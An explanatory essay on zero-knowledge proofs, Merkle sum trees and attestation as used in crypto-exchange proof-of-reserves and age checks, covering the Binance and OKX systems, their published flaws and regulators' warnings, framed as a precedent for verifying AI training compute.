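# Proof of reserves and zero-knowledge age checks as precedents for AI compute compliance

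## How to prove one fact and withhold the rest

Minimal disclosure means proving that a stated condition holds while revealing as little as possible of the data behind it. Crypto exchanges practise it when they publish evidence that they can repay their customers, and digital identity wallets practise it when they confirm a user's age to a website. Some researchers would use the same methods to let a regulator check how much computing power goes into an AI model. The three uses come down to three questions:

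- Does this exchange hold what it owes?
- Is this visitor over 18?
- Did this data centre stay below a compute limit?

(A compute limit is a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train an AI model.)

Each question has a yes-or-no answer, but the answer depends on records that somebody has good reason to keep private. The exchange would have to reveal its customers' balances, the visitor would have to show an identity card with a name and address, and the data centre would have to hand over its logs of who ran what on which chips. ZKProof, an initiative that writes open reference material on zero-knowledge proofs, puts proof of adulthood and proof of solvency at the top of its list of uses. It also describes a regulatory use, in which an auditor obtains proof that a process meets a set of requirements without learning how the firm met them.

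AI developers want secrecy mostly because the model is their product, and anyone with a copy of its weights (the numbers that training produces) can run it. Cloud firms also want secrecy because their logs would expose their customers' business. Regulators currently have little to rely on except the developer's word. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) points out that performance reports and model cards (fact sheets published with a model) are self-declared. Audits rely on documents that the developer supplies, so the developer can report selectively, and outsiders often cannot re-test a large proprietary model.

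### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. *Hash function*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists two properties an approved hash function should have. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. A landlord and a tenant who each keep a copy of a lease can compare the hashes of their copies over the phone. If the hashes match, the texts are identical, down to the last comma.

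A commitment is a short published value that fixes hidden data so that its owner cannot change the data later unnoticed. It works like a football prediction in a sealed envelope that a friend keeps until after the match. A hash alone does not hide the data well when there are few possible values. For example, the last hundred years contain only about 36,500 possible birth dates, and a laptop can hash them all almost instantly to find the one that matches. So the owner adds a long random number to the data before hashing and keeps that number private. Obici's *PoRv2*, which describes proof software that the security firm OtterSec built for exchanges, says every customer's record includes a random number because an attacker could otherwise try balances until the hash matched.

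A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes that commits to many records and lets someone check one record without seeing the rest in full. Suppose a school wants to commit to eight exam marks. It hashes each pupil's record, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, the four to get two, and the two to get one. It publishes this last hash, called the root, in the local newspaper. To check that her mark is included, a pupil needs her own record and three other hashes: her neighbour's, the adjoining pair's, and the one for the other half of the class. She uses these to recompute the root and compares the result with the published one. With a million records, she would need twenty hashes. She cannot tell from this check whether the school left out somebody else. Exchanges often use a Merkle sum tree, whose nodes also carry running totals, so that the root commits to a sum of customer balances.

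### Signatures and credentials

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, which is needed to make the signature, and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check it. Changing even one letter of the document makes the signature invalid. Signers normally sign a hash of the document instead of the whole text, as IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains, so the amount of data to sign stays small however long the document is.

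A credential, typically a digital driving licence, is a set of facts about a person or device that an issuer has signed and the person or device holds. The issuer is the body whose signature makes the credential believable, such as a state registry or a bank. The relying party is the website, firm or regulator that asks for a proof and acts on the answer. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), a standard from the web standards body W3C, calls the relying party a "verifier" and lets it decide which issuers to believe about which facts.

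Someone who shows a plastic licence at the door of a bar also reveals a name and an address. Selective disclosure avoids this by showing some fields of a credential and hiding the others. Two bars could still link the person's visits if both saw the same signature or serial number. Preventing that requires unlinkability, which means that two uses of a credential cannot be tied to each other or to the holder. A simple approximation is batch issuance, in which the issuer gives a user many single-use credentials so that each bar or website sees a different one. The bars can then no longer match their records, but the issuer could still link the visits if it kept the credentials' numbers and the bars passed theirs on.

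Digital rights advocates and age-check firms disagree about how much power this leaves with the issuer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets* (Barnett, 2026) that the issuer could track every use of an age credential, and that a government could pressure the issuer to cut a person off. AVPA, the trade association of age-check firms, replied that the technology requires neither a single issuer nor central infrastructure, and that a properly designed system keeps the issuer from learning where people present their proofs. AVPA has a commercial interest, but it seems right about tracking, because a phone can prove something about a signed credential without contacting the signer. Its reply doesn't resolve the concern about cutting people off, because no design helps a person if the issuer refuses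 them a credential in the first place.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, suppose someone has two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ without saying which is which. The friend takes the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, then brings them out and asks whether he swapped them. Someone who can see the colours will always answer correctly. Someone bluffing with two red balls would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is one in 2^20, or about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the friend has good grounds to believe that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

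According to ZKProof, a zero-knowledge proof system must be complete (an honest prover with a true statement succeeds), sound (a dishonest prover with a false statement fails) and zero-knowledge (the verifier learns only that the statement is true).

Twenty rounds of questions would be inconvenient on a website. The usual solution, which Scaramuzza and colleagues describe, is to replace the friend's random choices with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. The prover cannot predict or steer that hash, and the proof becomes one self-contained file that anyone can check later.

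For records in place of balls, the prover needs a circuit, which is the fixed list of arithmetic checks that a zero-knowledge proof shows the hidden data pass. ZKProof writes one out for age. Let today be Y2-M2-D2 and the hidden birth date Y1-M1-D1. The visitor is at least 18 if one of these holds:

- Y2 > Y1 + 18
- Y2 = Y1 + 18 and M2 > M1
- Y2 = Y1 + 18 and M2 = M1 and D2 ≥ D1

Someone born on 14 March 2008 who visits on 7 October 2026 meets the middle condition, because the years differ by exactly 18 and October comes after March. The general form is C(x, w) = y, where C is the circuit, x is the public input (here, today's date), w is the hidden data and y is the answer.

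Scaramuzza and colleagues use the example of a benefits office that needs to know whether a citizen earns less than $30,000. Taken literally, their circuit proves only that some number below 30,000 exists. A 15-year-old could likewise pass a similar age circuit by entering her grandmother's birth date. ZKProof's version of the age check prevents this by requiring the prover to know a certificate that is tied to her identity, signed by an authority, and contains a suitable birth date. The circuit checks both the signature and the date. Google Wallet's age proof works this way.

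### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation is the machine equivalent of a signed licence. It is a statement about a device's identity or software, signed with a key built into the device's chip. Similarly, a passenger trusts the fare on a taxi meter because an inspector sealed the meter and the driver cannot open it without breaking the seal.

In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out the steps of remote attestation for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. When the device starts, code in read-only memory measures the next piece of software before running it, usually by taking its hash. That software measures the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. The device signs the measurements, and a verifier compares them with known good values and reports the result to the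 relying party. The verifier accepts the signature because the manufacturer has vouched for the chip's key. Birkholz and colleagues compare one arrangement to a background check in which an employer calls a candidate's old university. In one of their use cases, a manufacturer's server releases a confidential machine-learning model only to a device that has passed attestation.

They also warn that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible. This is a modest problem for a bank checking its own laptops, but a bigger one when the party being inspected owns the chips. An attestation also covers only the device that makes it, so attestations alone would not reveal a chip that never reports.

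### What a valid proof leaves open

With a valid zero-knowledge proof, a false statement about the committed data is very unlikely to pass verification, and the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

Both guarantees have limits. ZKProof notes that some systems hold only against cheats with limited computing power, which is tolerable because all real cheats are limited in this way. Faulty code is the more practical danger. Obici's firm reports that a subtle bug let an attacker prove mathematically impossible statements in six systems for proving that a program ran correctly. The statement being proved can also reveal a lot. In *When ZKPs aren't enough and what it means for age verification policy*, Celi gives the example of a proof that someone's age is between 20 and 21, which nearly reveals the exact age. She adds that the website, the issuing government and the user's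 location can together identify one person, even when the proof itself leaks nothing.

No proof of this sort can guarantee that the committed data are true, complete or current. Sporny and colleagues state in their standard that checking a credential establishes who issued it and that it is still valid, but not that its claims are true. Obici acknowledges the same limits for exchanges. His software proves that the published total equals the sum of the listed balances and that no listed account has a negative net balance. It does not check that the asset prices in the calculation match the market, and its figures date from the moment of the proof. An exchange can also leave its largest creditor off the list and still produce a valid proof about everyone else, and every run ends with a notice that "we cannot guarantee that all users were included in the proof".

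### Five questions for any such proof

A relying party therefore has to get part of its assurance from outside the mathematics. Five questions help to locate that part.

1. Who vouches for the input? A state registry signs a birth date and has no stake in whether the holder gets into a website. An exchange draws up the list of its own debts, so the party under suspicion is also the source. Celi makes an authoritative document the starting point of any such system, and people without one are shut out, including an estimated 850 million worldwide who lack formal identification.

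2. Who would notice an omission? A customer can look for her own account in a Merkle tree, if she bothers. At an age check the matter hardly arises, since a visitor who shows nothing does not get in. A training run missing from a data centre's records has no obvious victim to complain about it.

3. How fresh is the proof? Kidnappers photograph a hostage with that day's newspaper, and attestation uses the same trick: the verifier sends a random number and the device signs it along with its measurements. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft, defines freshness in this way, as a sign that the device made the evidence for the current request. This defeats replay, in which somebody sends an old proof again. It does nothing for old data. A birth date never goes stale, whereas an exchange's money can leave a second after the snapshot, the single moment at which it records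 balances for a report.

4. Who checks it? A website's software checks every visitor, because otherwise the door stays shut. Checking an exchange is voluntary work. Obici explains how customers can download a program and run it themselves, or else consult a server that OtterSec operates, in which case they are trusting the firm that also wrote the software.

5. What legal effect does it have? Technical standards do not settle this. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) offers guidelines on using zero-knowledge proofs for privacy, with age verification among its examples, but they are voluntary, and NIST is still working towards standards of its own. The effect comes from whatever law or regulator asked the question. EFF counts online age-check laws in about half of the US states, and under such a law a proof can decide whether a website has done its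 duty, provided that the regulator accepts the method. If no law requires a reserve report, an exchange can simply stop publishing one.

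## Reserve reports after the FTX collapse

In early November 2022, customers of FTX, then one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, rushed to withdraw their money. Within days FTX stopped paying out and filed for bankruptcy. About $8 billion of customer funds was missing, largely because FTX had let Alameda Research, a trading firm with the same main owner, use it. Customers' account pages had shown their full balances the whole time.

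After FTX collapsed, customers of other exchanges could not tell whether their own balances were any safer. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) explains that an exchange usually pools its customers' coins in a few large accounts so it can keep most coins offline and settle transfers between customers without a Bitcoin transaction. Anyone can see those accounts on the blockchain (Bitcoin's public ledger), but not whose coins they hold. So within weeks of the collapse, Binance, OKX, Crypto.com and others published proofs of reserves, evidence that an exchange controls assets at least equal to its stated customer balances at a given moment.

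Exchanges had tried to prove their reserves before FTX collapsed. In 2011, Mt. Gox, once the largest exchange, answered sceptical customers by moving more than 420,000 bitcoin in a single transaction. The transfer showed that it had the coins, but not how many it owed, and it exposed the size of the business and the addresses it used. Mt. Gox never did this again, and it collapsed in 2014 after losing over $450 million in customer assets.

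A useful proof must therefore cover both assets and debts. The exchange proves its assets by signing a message with each account's private key, or by moving a small amount on request. For its debts, it needs a proof of liabilities, which commits to what it owes its customers. Greg Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, first proposed doing this with Merkle trees in 2013, according to *Provisions*, a Princeton CITP blog post on research by Dagher and colleagues. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) credits the design jointly to Maxwell and Peter Todd, another Bitcoin developer.

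### A tree with four customers

Suppose an exchange owes Alice 5 BTC, Bob 3, Carol 7 and Dave 1. It builds a Merkle sum tree, adding the balances in pairs until one total remains:

```
               16
         8            8
      5     3      7     1
   Alice   Bob  Carol   Dave
```

Every number in the tree has a hash. Alice's is hA = H(5 | her customer number | a random number), where H is the hash function and the bars separate the items. The node above Alice and Bob has the hash hAB = H(8 | hA | hB). The root's hash is H(16 | hAB | hCD), and the exchange publishes it with the total of 16.

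Alice receives her random number, Bob's entry (the number 3 and the hash hB) and the entry for Carol and Dave together (the number 8 and the hash hCD). Then she does the following:

1. She computes hA from her own balance, customer number and random number.
2. She adds 5 and 3 to get 8, and hashes 8 with hA and hB to get hAB.
3. She adds 8 and 8 to get 16, and hashes 16 with hAB and hCD.
4. She compares the result with the published root.

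If they match, the total includes her 5 BTC. But she also learns that her neighbour in the tree, whose name she doesn't see, has exactly 3 BTC, and that the other two customers have 8 BTC between them. Everybody can also see that the exchange owes 16 BTC, which it may regard as a business secret.

Todd (2014), in *Privacy-Protecting Proof of Reserves without the Moon-Math and without the backup angst*, showed that an attacker who pays money into Bob's account and watches which totals change can work out an upper limit on Bob's balance. The attacker may get the exact figure with a proof from the account next to Bob's. Todd quotes an employee of the exchange Kraken who thought that the method sacrificed too much security and privacy, and that a private auditor's report would serve customers better.

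One simple remedy is to split each balance over several leaves and shuffle them, as Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues (2020) describe in *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities*. A customer who sees someone else's leaf then learns only part of that person's balance. Binance and OKX later adopted zero-knowledge proofs, which let outsiders check the total without seeing individual balances.

### Three ways to shrink the total

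An exchange that has lost money wants the root to show a smaller total. Suppose ours has lost 10 BTC and has only 6 left. It can invent a fifth customer with a balance of −10, so that the total at the root becomes 5 + 3 + 7 + 1 − 10 = 6 and the exchange looks solvent.

The exchange has to choose carefully where to put the −10, because a customer whose proof contains a negative number should complain. It puts Bob, Carol and the invented customer in one branch, which adds up to 3 + 7 − 10 = 0, and Alice and Dave in the other. Alice and Dave suspect nothing, because they see only a branch worth 0 and a total of 6. Bob and Carol would both find a negative number if they checked. The exchange could have reached the same total, with the same risk of being caught, by recording Bob and Carol at zero. Chalkias and colleagues prove that this holds for trees of any size, so a cheating exchange gains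 nothing from negative balances as long as customers' software rejects them.

Hu, Zhang and Guo published a more serious flaw in 2019. It works even if every customer checks. In the original tree, the hash of a node covers the node's total but not the two balances that went into it. Bob's own hash does contain his balance, but Alice can't open it, because she doesn't know his customer number or his random number. The exchange can therefore tell Alice one thing about Bob and tell Bob another about Alice. In the example, it can write 5 for Alice and Bob together, 7 for Carol and Dave together, and 7 at the root:

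| Customer | Own balance | Neighbour's balance, as told to this customer | Other pair's balance, as told to this customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Bob | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Carol | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |

All four customers arrive at the published root, but the exchange has reported 7 BTC of debt instead of 16. With this trick, the reported total never needs to exceed the largest single balance. Customers can detect it only by comparing their proofs with each other.

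The fix is to hash the two balances as separate inputs instead of hashing their sum. The node above Alice and Bob becomes H(5 | 3 | hA | hB) instead of H(8 | hA | hB). If the exchange tells Alice that Bob has 0, she computes a different hash and her root doesn't match. Chalkias and colleagues adopted this fix, but in 2020 they still described Maxwell's scheme as the dominant one in the industry.

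*Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges* (Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji, 2022) describes mistakes that some exchanges introduced into proofs in live use. Some exchanges had cut hashes to 8 bytes, which makes it feasible to find two different records with the same hash in about four billion attempts. Some systems also did not guarantee each customer a unique ID. If Alice and Erin both have 5 BTC and nothing in the leaf tells them apart, the exchange can show them both the same leaf and count the 5 BTC once.

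### Who checks, and whose coins are they?

The third way to cheat is to leave customers out, and fixing the hashes can't prevent it. Detection depends on how many customers check. If k out of N customers check at random and the exchange has falsified t balances, Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues put its chance of going undetected at no more than (1 − k/N)^t. If one customer in 2,000 checks, an exchange that drops 10,000 accounts has less than a 1% chance of going undetected. If it drops only its ten largest accounts, the chance is about 99.5%.

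Customers also do not check at random. Mohamed and Karame point out that an exchange can try to predict who will check. It can also offer a big customer priority for withdrawals in return for agreeing to be listed with a balance of zero and not to check. If the exchange breaks the deal, the customer can still check later and complain like any other victim. Checking is also difficult for ordinary users, and *LPOR* (2026), a proposal for a simpler system, lists this poor usability as a main weakness of Merkle proofs.

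In the asset half of the proof, a signature proves that an exchange can use a key, but not that it owns the coins, and cryptography can't fix this. Todd gave the example of a small bank that runs short and borrows a signature from a big one. Both banks then show the same coins to different customers, who are unlikely to compare the proofs. His remedy was to tie each coin on the blockchain to one named institution. Dagher and colleagues proposed an extension that reveals when two exchanges use the same address, but it works only if they run their proofs at the same time, and it can't detect coins borrowed from a private lender. Exchanges have often taken snapshots a month apart, which leaves plenty of time to return borrowed coins.

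### Mazars's report for Binance

After FTX collapsed, many exchanges brought in accountants whose names the public would recognise. Binance, the largest exchange, hired the international accounting firm Mazars, whose South African affiliate signed *Binance POR Report 7 December 2022* (2022). The report covered bitcoin and two "wrapped" versions (tokens that stand for bitcoin on other blockchains) as of 23:59:59 UTC on 22 November 2022. It did not cover the other coins that Binance held for customers, except as collateral for loans.

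Mazars worked through ten procedures that it had agreed with Binance. The main ones were these:

- It obtained a list of addresses from Binance and looked up their balances on the blockchains itself.
- For some addresses, it told Binance to move a set amount at a set time and watched the transaction go through. For some online wallets, it only checked that a public blockchain website had labelled them as Binance's. Such websites add labels on request and do not test who has the keys.
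- It read the scripts that extract customer balances from Binance's database, relying on Binance's explanation of the settings, and watched Binance run them.
- It built a Merkle tree from the result, so that customers could look for themselves.

Binance owed customers 597,602 BTC and held 582,486, or 97% of that amount. It had also lent customers about 21,860 BTC, which appeared in the data as negative balances. Mazars subtracted these loans, which reduced the debt to 575,742 BTC and raised the ratio to 101%. Subtracting them is defensible, since the borrowers had pledged other coins as security. Mazars obtained a list of that security from Binance but gave no figures for it, so whether Binance had enough bitcoin depended on assets that the report did not otherwise examine.

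Critics quickly attacked Binance's reserve report. One accounting professor called it "worthless", according to Fortune's *Binance says full audit of balance sheet to be delayed* (2023). John Reed Stark, a former head of internet enforcement at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called it a red flag because it included no review of internal controls and no assurance that the numbers were correct, as Blockworks reported in *Binance Shows ‘Proof’ It Has All Your Bitcoin*.

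Mazars's work for Binance was an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, which is narrower than an audit. The client chooses the procedures, and the accountant only reports the results. Mazars stated that it gave no opinion or assurance, made no claim that the procedures were appropriate, and had no duty to be independent of Binance.

In a US audit of a public company, the auditor must be independent and follow standards that the company can't negotiate. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances as a whole, including its debts, results and cash flows. Inspectors can later review the auditor's work. An auditor who suspects that assets are on loan can look for the loan, while an accountant hired to carry out a list of agreed procedures can stop when the list is finished.

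On 16 December, nine days after the date on the report, a Binance spokesperson confirmed that Mazars was pausing work for all its crypto clients, including KuCoin and Crypto.com, according to The Block's *Mazars to pause all crypto exchange proof-of-reserves reports* (2022). Mazars said it had paused its reserve reports because it was worried about how the public read them, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Trusted Professional's *Mazars Pauses Work on Crypto Clients*. Binance said that it had asked other large firms, including the Big Four, who were unwilling to do such work for a private crypto company. It also said it was developing Merkle tree proofs.

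Armanino, another accounting firm with many crypto clients, had announced its own exit a day earlier. It faced a class-action lawsuit over its audit of FTX.US, FTX's American arm, for 2021. According to the Blockworks article *Crypto auditors risk suspension over misleading claims*, the plaintiffs alleged that Armanino had failed to spot irregularities. Since the disputed work was an actual audit, the word "audit" alone should offer only limited reassurance.

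### The regulators' warnings

Dagher and colleagues noted in 2015 that a body of US state bank supervisors had proposed requiring exchanges to demonstrate solvency, preferably by cryptographic proof. By contrast, after FTX collapsed, federal bodies focused on how little customers could infer from reserve reports.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies. On 8 March 2023, staff in its investor advocate's office warned in *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* that reserve reports are not audits and give the public no "meaningful assurance". An exchange could borrow assets for the day of the check, or lend them out the day after. The reports also give no assurance about internal controls. CoinDesk, in *Crypto Sector’s Reserve Reports Can’t Be Trusted, Says U.S. Audit Watchdog*, named Kraken, Crypto.com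 and Binance as firms that used such reports.

The staff also wrote that the procedures "likely do not address" what the exchange owes. That was too broad a criticism of the Binance report, which compared assets with customer balances. The criticism is fair if it refers to all debts, since a loan from a bank or a hedge fund would not appear on a list of customer balances.

Paul Munter, then the SEC's chief accountant, addressed accountants on 27 July 2023 in *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto “Assurance” Work*. Some crypto firms had suggested that their reviews were as good as an audit, or even more precise, which Munter called false. He advised accountants who find a client making such claims to consider a "noisy withdrawal", which means dropping the client and saying so publicly, or telling the SEC if that is not enough. He also reminded accounting firms that misleading descriptions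 of their work could make them liable for fraud, and that the SEC could bar them from practising before it.

The SEC's investor education office then published a bulletin, *Investors in the Crypto Asset Markets Should Exercise Caution*, which Atwood (2023) described as a record of Munter's remarks. The office told investors that a firm presenting a reserve report as equal or superior to an audit is a red flag. All three documents give the views of staff and have no legal force, whereas South Korea and some other jurisdictions have since turned to binding rules.

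Exchanges and their supporters reply that partial evidence is better than none. Nic Carter argues for routine reporting across the industry in *Proof of Reserves*, though he concedes that an exchange can borrow coins temporarily to pass a reserve check. Esther Mallowah of the ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, also thought the reports were "better than nothing", but not the complete picture that investors need.

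This argument has some merit. An exchange with a gap as large as FTX's that published a sound Merkle proof every month could hide the gap only by borrowing billions each time, leaving out a great many customers, or getting a few very rich ones to keep quiet. It might manage, but each method involves more people who could talk. Still, partial evidence helps only readers who know which part is missing. A customer who takes a report on one coin at one moment as proof that an exchange is sound may keep her savings there when she would otherwise have withdrawn them. Mazars gave this sort of misunderstanding as its reason for stopping its reserve reports, and it was best placed to see how exchanges were using its name.

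### Who kept publishing

Several exchanges kept reporting regularly without the accountants, which is better than one might have expected from a voluntary practice that began in a panic. OKX had published 45 consecutive monthly snapshots by July 2026, and Binance, Bybit and Kraken have also reported regularly since 2022, according to the news site Protos.

Crypto.com published one reserve report, on 9 December 2022. Its chief executive, Kris Marszalek, called it an important step in restoring trust. Mazars, which prepared the report, suspended its crypto business a week later. Protos found no further report for the whole platform in the nearly four years since. Crypto.com now gives regular reserve figures only for its own wrapped bitcoin token. It still tells customers on its website that it holds all their assets one-to-one and is working with Mazars to add more coins to its "subsequent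 verifications".

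## Zero-knowledge proofs of customer balances at Binance and OKX

Binance and OKX kept reporting and changed how they proved what they owed customers. Binance announced a zero-knowledge system on 10 February 2023, and OKX followed in late April, according to The Block's *OKX adds ZK-Starks to proof of reserves verification* (2023).

Binance's first tree, from November 2022, stored only hashes, so customers did not see parts of each other's balances, but its root did not contain a total. A customer could check that she was in the tree, but not that Binance had added up the balances correctly or that the tree contained no invented accounts with negative balances. Binance acknowledged both weaknesses when it explained the new system.

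### What the circuit checks

Imagine a table with one row for each customer. For each coin, the row has two figures: how much the customer has (her equity) and how much she has borrowed (her debt). The exchange keeps the table private. It publishes the root of a Merkle tree built from the rows, the price it used for each coin, and the total equity and debt. The circuit then checks the following:

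1. Every figure is a whole number between zero and a fixed maximum, so nobody can hide a negative number in a row.
2. No customer owes more than she has, once the circuit has converted all her coins to dollars.
3. The coins that a customer has pledged as collateral cover her loans. (Binance added this check later.)
4. The rows add up to the published totals.
5. Hashing the same rows produces the published root.

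If customer i has e_ij of coin j and owes d_ij of it, and the coin's price is P_j, the second check is that Σ_j P_j(e_ij − d_ij) ≥ 0 for every i. The fourth is that E_j = Σ_i e_ij and D_j = Σ_i d_ij for every j, where E_j and D_j are the published totals.

The last check is needed because the exchange could otherwise run all the others on an invented table. It lets Alice use her own record and a few hashes to recompute the root as before and know that the total includes her coins. She no longer learns anything about Bob, because the hashes she receives do not come with balances.

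The second check looks at a customer's whole account because a balance in a single coin can legitimately be negative. In Binance's example, Alice deposits 10,000 BUSD, a token worth a dollar, and borrows 2 BNB, another coin, each worth 1,000 BUSD. She sells one BNB to Bob. She now has 11,000 BUSD and 1 BNB but owes 2 BNB, so her BNB balance is −1, while her total account is still worth 10,000 BUSD. An invented customer with −10 BTC and nothing else would fail the check because the account's total value would be negative.

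### Invented borrowers

But an invented customer can pass if the account also holds something else. Suppose the exchange from the previous section still owes 16 BTC and has only 6. It invents Frank, who has "deposited" $2 million worth of a coin that hardly anyone trades and "borrowed" 10 BTC, worth $1 million. Frank's account has a net value of $1 million, so the circuit accepts it. After subtracting his loan, the exchange seems to owe only the 6 BTC it has. It must also show Frank's obscure coins among its reserves, but this costs little if it issued the coin itself. If real customers ask for their bitcoin and nobody wants to buy the obscure coin, the exchange can't repay them all.

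ForkLog's *Expert Identifies Vulnerability in Binance's Reserve Audit Mechanism* reported that Enrico Bottazzi, of the research organisation Privacy Scaling Explorations, had described this attack on Binance's system. He suggested adding information about each customer's collateral to the proof, and Binance had already proposed something similar. Binance's *Proof of Reserves (PoR) Verification System Upgrade* (2024) announced that the exchange now included collateral and applied a "haircut", counting it at less than its market price. Binance said this was because large holdings and little-traded coins would fetch less in a forced sale. The instructions for Binance's code, *zkmerkle-proof-of-solvency* (2023), list separate collateral figures for ordinary loans and for two kinds of margin trading (trading with borrowed money).

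This is an improvement on the Mazars report, which gave no figures for the collateral behind customers' loans. It makes including Frank more expensive but doesn't rule it out, because his collateral will still look sufficient if the exchange overvalues its own coin.

### Binance's batches and keys

Binance uses a zk-SNARK, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. One proof could not cover tens of millions of customers, so Binance split them into batches of 864. Each batch starts from the totals and root that the previous batch ended with and adds its own customers. A 32-core server needed about 110 seconds to prove a batch, while checking the proof took less than a millisecond. Binance planned to run 1,000 provers at once and finish in two hours for about $1,000, so computing costs hardly justify reporting only once a month.

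A circuit with room for 350 kinds of coin does unnecessary work for a customer who owns only three. The later code therefore sorts customers into two groups, those with up to 50 kinds of coin and those with more. Its instructions give batch sizes of 700 and 92 for the two groups, but the names of the key files listed in the same document suggest 580 and 128.

A weakness of Binance's system is that customers cannot check whether the secret numbers used to set it up were destroyed. The system uses Groth16, a zk-SNARK that needs one key for making proofs and another for checking them. Generating these keys, a step called the trusted setup, requires secret random numbers. Anyone who kept the numbers could produce proofs of false statements that pass the check. If Binance carries out the setup alone, customers have to trust it to destroy the numbers, although the proof is supposed to remove the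 need to trust Binance.

The usual solution is a ceremony in which many people each contribute a secret. The keys are safe if at least one participant destroys their secret. Binance said in 2023 that it was working on such a setup. *Proof of Reserves from Polynomial Commitment*, a later post on the forum of BNB Chain (a blockchain Binance launched), called a new setup "challenging in practice" and announced a replacement that would reuse setups carried out by others. But Binance's code, last updated in March 2025, still included a program that generates a new pair of keys for each circuit, which suggests that Binance had not adopted the replacement.

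### The bug in the first version

*Binance zk-SNARKs Proof of Solvency* (Ciattaglia, Barwikowski and colleagues, 2023), an assessment of the code published by the security firm Hacken four days after Binance's announcement, reported a critical flaw. The flaw let the exchange invent customer debt and so reduce the amount it appeared to owe.

For each coin, the code packed three figures into one long number before hashing it:

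total equity × 2^128 + total debt × 2^64 + price

This is like writing three two-digit numbers side by side. Equity of 50, debt of 2 and a price of 3 become 500203. The code never checked that the price fitted into its space, so equity of 50, debt of 1 and a price of 103 also give 500203 (500,000 + 100 + 103). Two different sets of figures therefore had the same hash, which linked one batch to the next.

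A dishonest exchange could end one batch with a coin's true price and start the next with an enormous one, without changing the hash. It could fill that second batch with 864 invented customers who had huge debts and a single coin at the inflated price. The circuit would accept them because the coin would appear to cover their debts. The exchange could then switch back to the true price, and the public would see nothing unusual.

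Hacken published a demonstration of the flaw, and Binance adopted Hacken's fix. Binance also fixed a second bug that let total debt overflow into total equity, though a cheating exchange would have gained nothing from it. Ciattaglia and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on proofs generated before the fixes, even if they appeared valid. They did not report that Binance had exploited the first flaw.

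Outsiders found the flaw in only a few days, which is a good argument for publishing the code. But the flaw also shows a disadvantage of hiding balances. In the plain sum tree, an invented negative balance turns up in some real customers' proofs, and they can complain. In a zero-knowledge system, nobody outside the exchange can see that a customer has an absurd balance, so the proof is reliable only if the circuit is correct.

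### OKX and PoRv2

The first version of OKX's proof system needed nine 64-core machines for 36 hours and produced about 1.2 GB of proof data, according to OKX's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024). The second version, which OKX described in October 2024, needs one 10-core machine for three hours and produces about 500 KB. The proof is small because OKX uses recursion, which means proving that other proofs are valid. OKX first makes a proof for each batch of 1,024 accounts. It then combines these proofs 64 at a time, and repeats this with the results until a single proof remains. Three rounds are enough for 268 million accounts.

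OKX calls its proof a zk-STARK. The T stands for "transparent", which means that the setup involves no secret that someone has to destroy. OtterSec uses the same proving software, Plonky2, in *plonky2_por* but calls the result a SNARK. Neither system needs a trusted setup, which is the important point for customers.

OtterSec built PoRv2 with the exchange Backpack and based the design on OKX's. PoRv2 proves a separate total for each coin, while OKX's circuit, as OKX describes it, adds up equity and debt in dollars across all coins. A combined dollar total could stay the same even if an exchange had secretly swapped its customers' bitcoin for something less useful.

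| | Binance (2023) | OKX (2024) | PoRv2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts in a batch | 864 | 1,024 | 512 |
| Result | One proof per batch | One proof, about 500 KB | One proof, under 500 KB |
| Reported time | 2 hours on 1,000 provers | 3 hours on one 10-core machine | 8 minutes for 750,000 accounts on one Mac |
| Trusted setup | Yes | No | No |
| Proven totals | For each coin | In dollars | For each coin |

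The times come from the developers themselves and cover different numbers of customers and coins, so they allow only a rough comparison. Still, they show that producing a proof no longer takes much computing. Obici wrote that OtterSec and Backpack were working towards a new proof every 24 hours.

PoRv2 also lets the exchange publish the whole Merkle tree, with hashes in place of customer records. This helps with a problem that Ciattaglia and colleagues found at Binance. Customers downloaded the root from Binance's website together with their own data and had no way to check that everyone received the same root, so an exchange could have shown different trees to different customers. Hacken recommended publishing the root on a blockchain or having an outside auditor sign it.

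Even with PoRv2, a customer's assurance depends on which check they run. In OtterSec's example, the quick check confirms in 14 milliseconds that a customer is in the tree, but it reads the circuit description from the exchange's file. The full check rebuilds the circuit, which can take several minutes. If nobody ran the full check, a dishonest exchange could supply a circuit with one of the conditions removed without being detected.

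### Why the assets stayed public

The zero-knowledge proofs at Binance and OKX cover only debts. For assets, exchanges mostly publish lists of their addresses so that anyone can look up the balances. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023) points out that an address on a list proves nothing unless the exchange also shows that it controls the private key, which it can do by signing a message. The message should contain something recent, such as the hash of the latest block, because otherwise the signature shows only that the exchange had the key at some point in the past.

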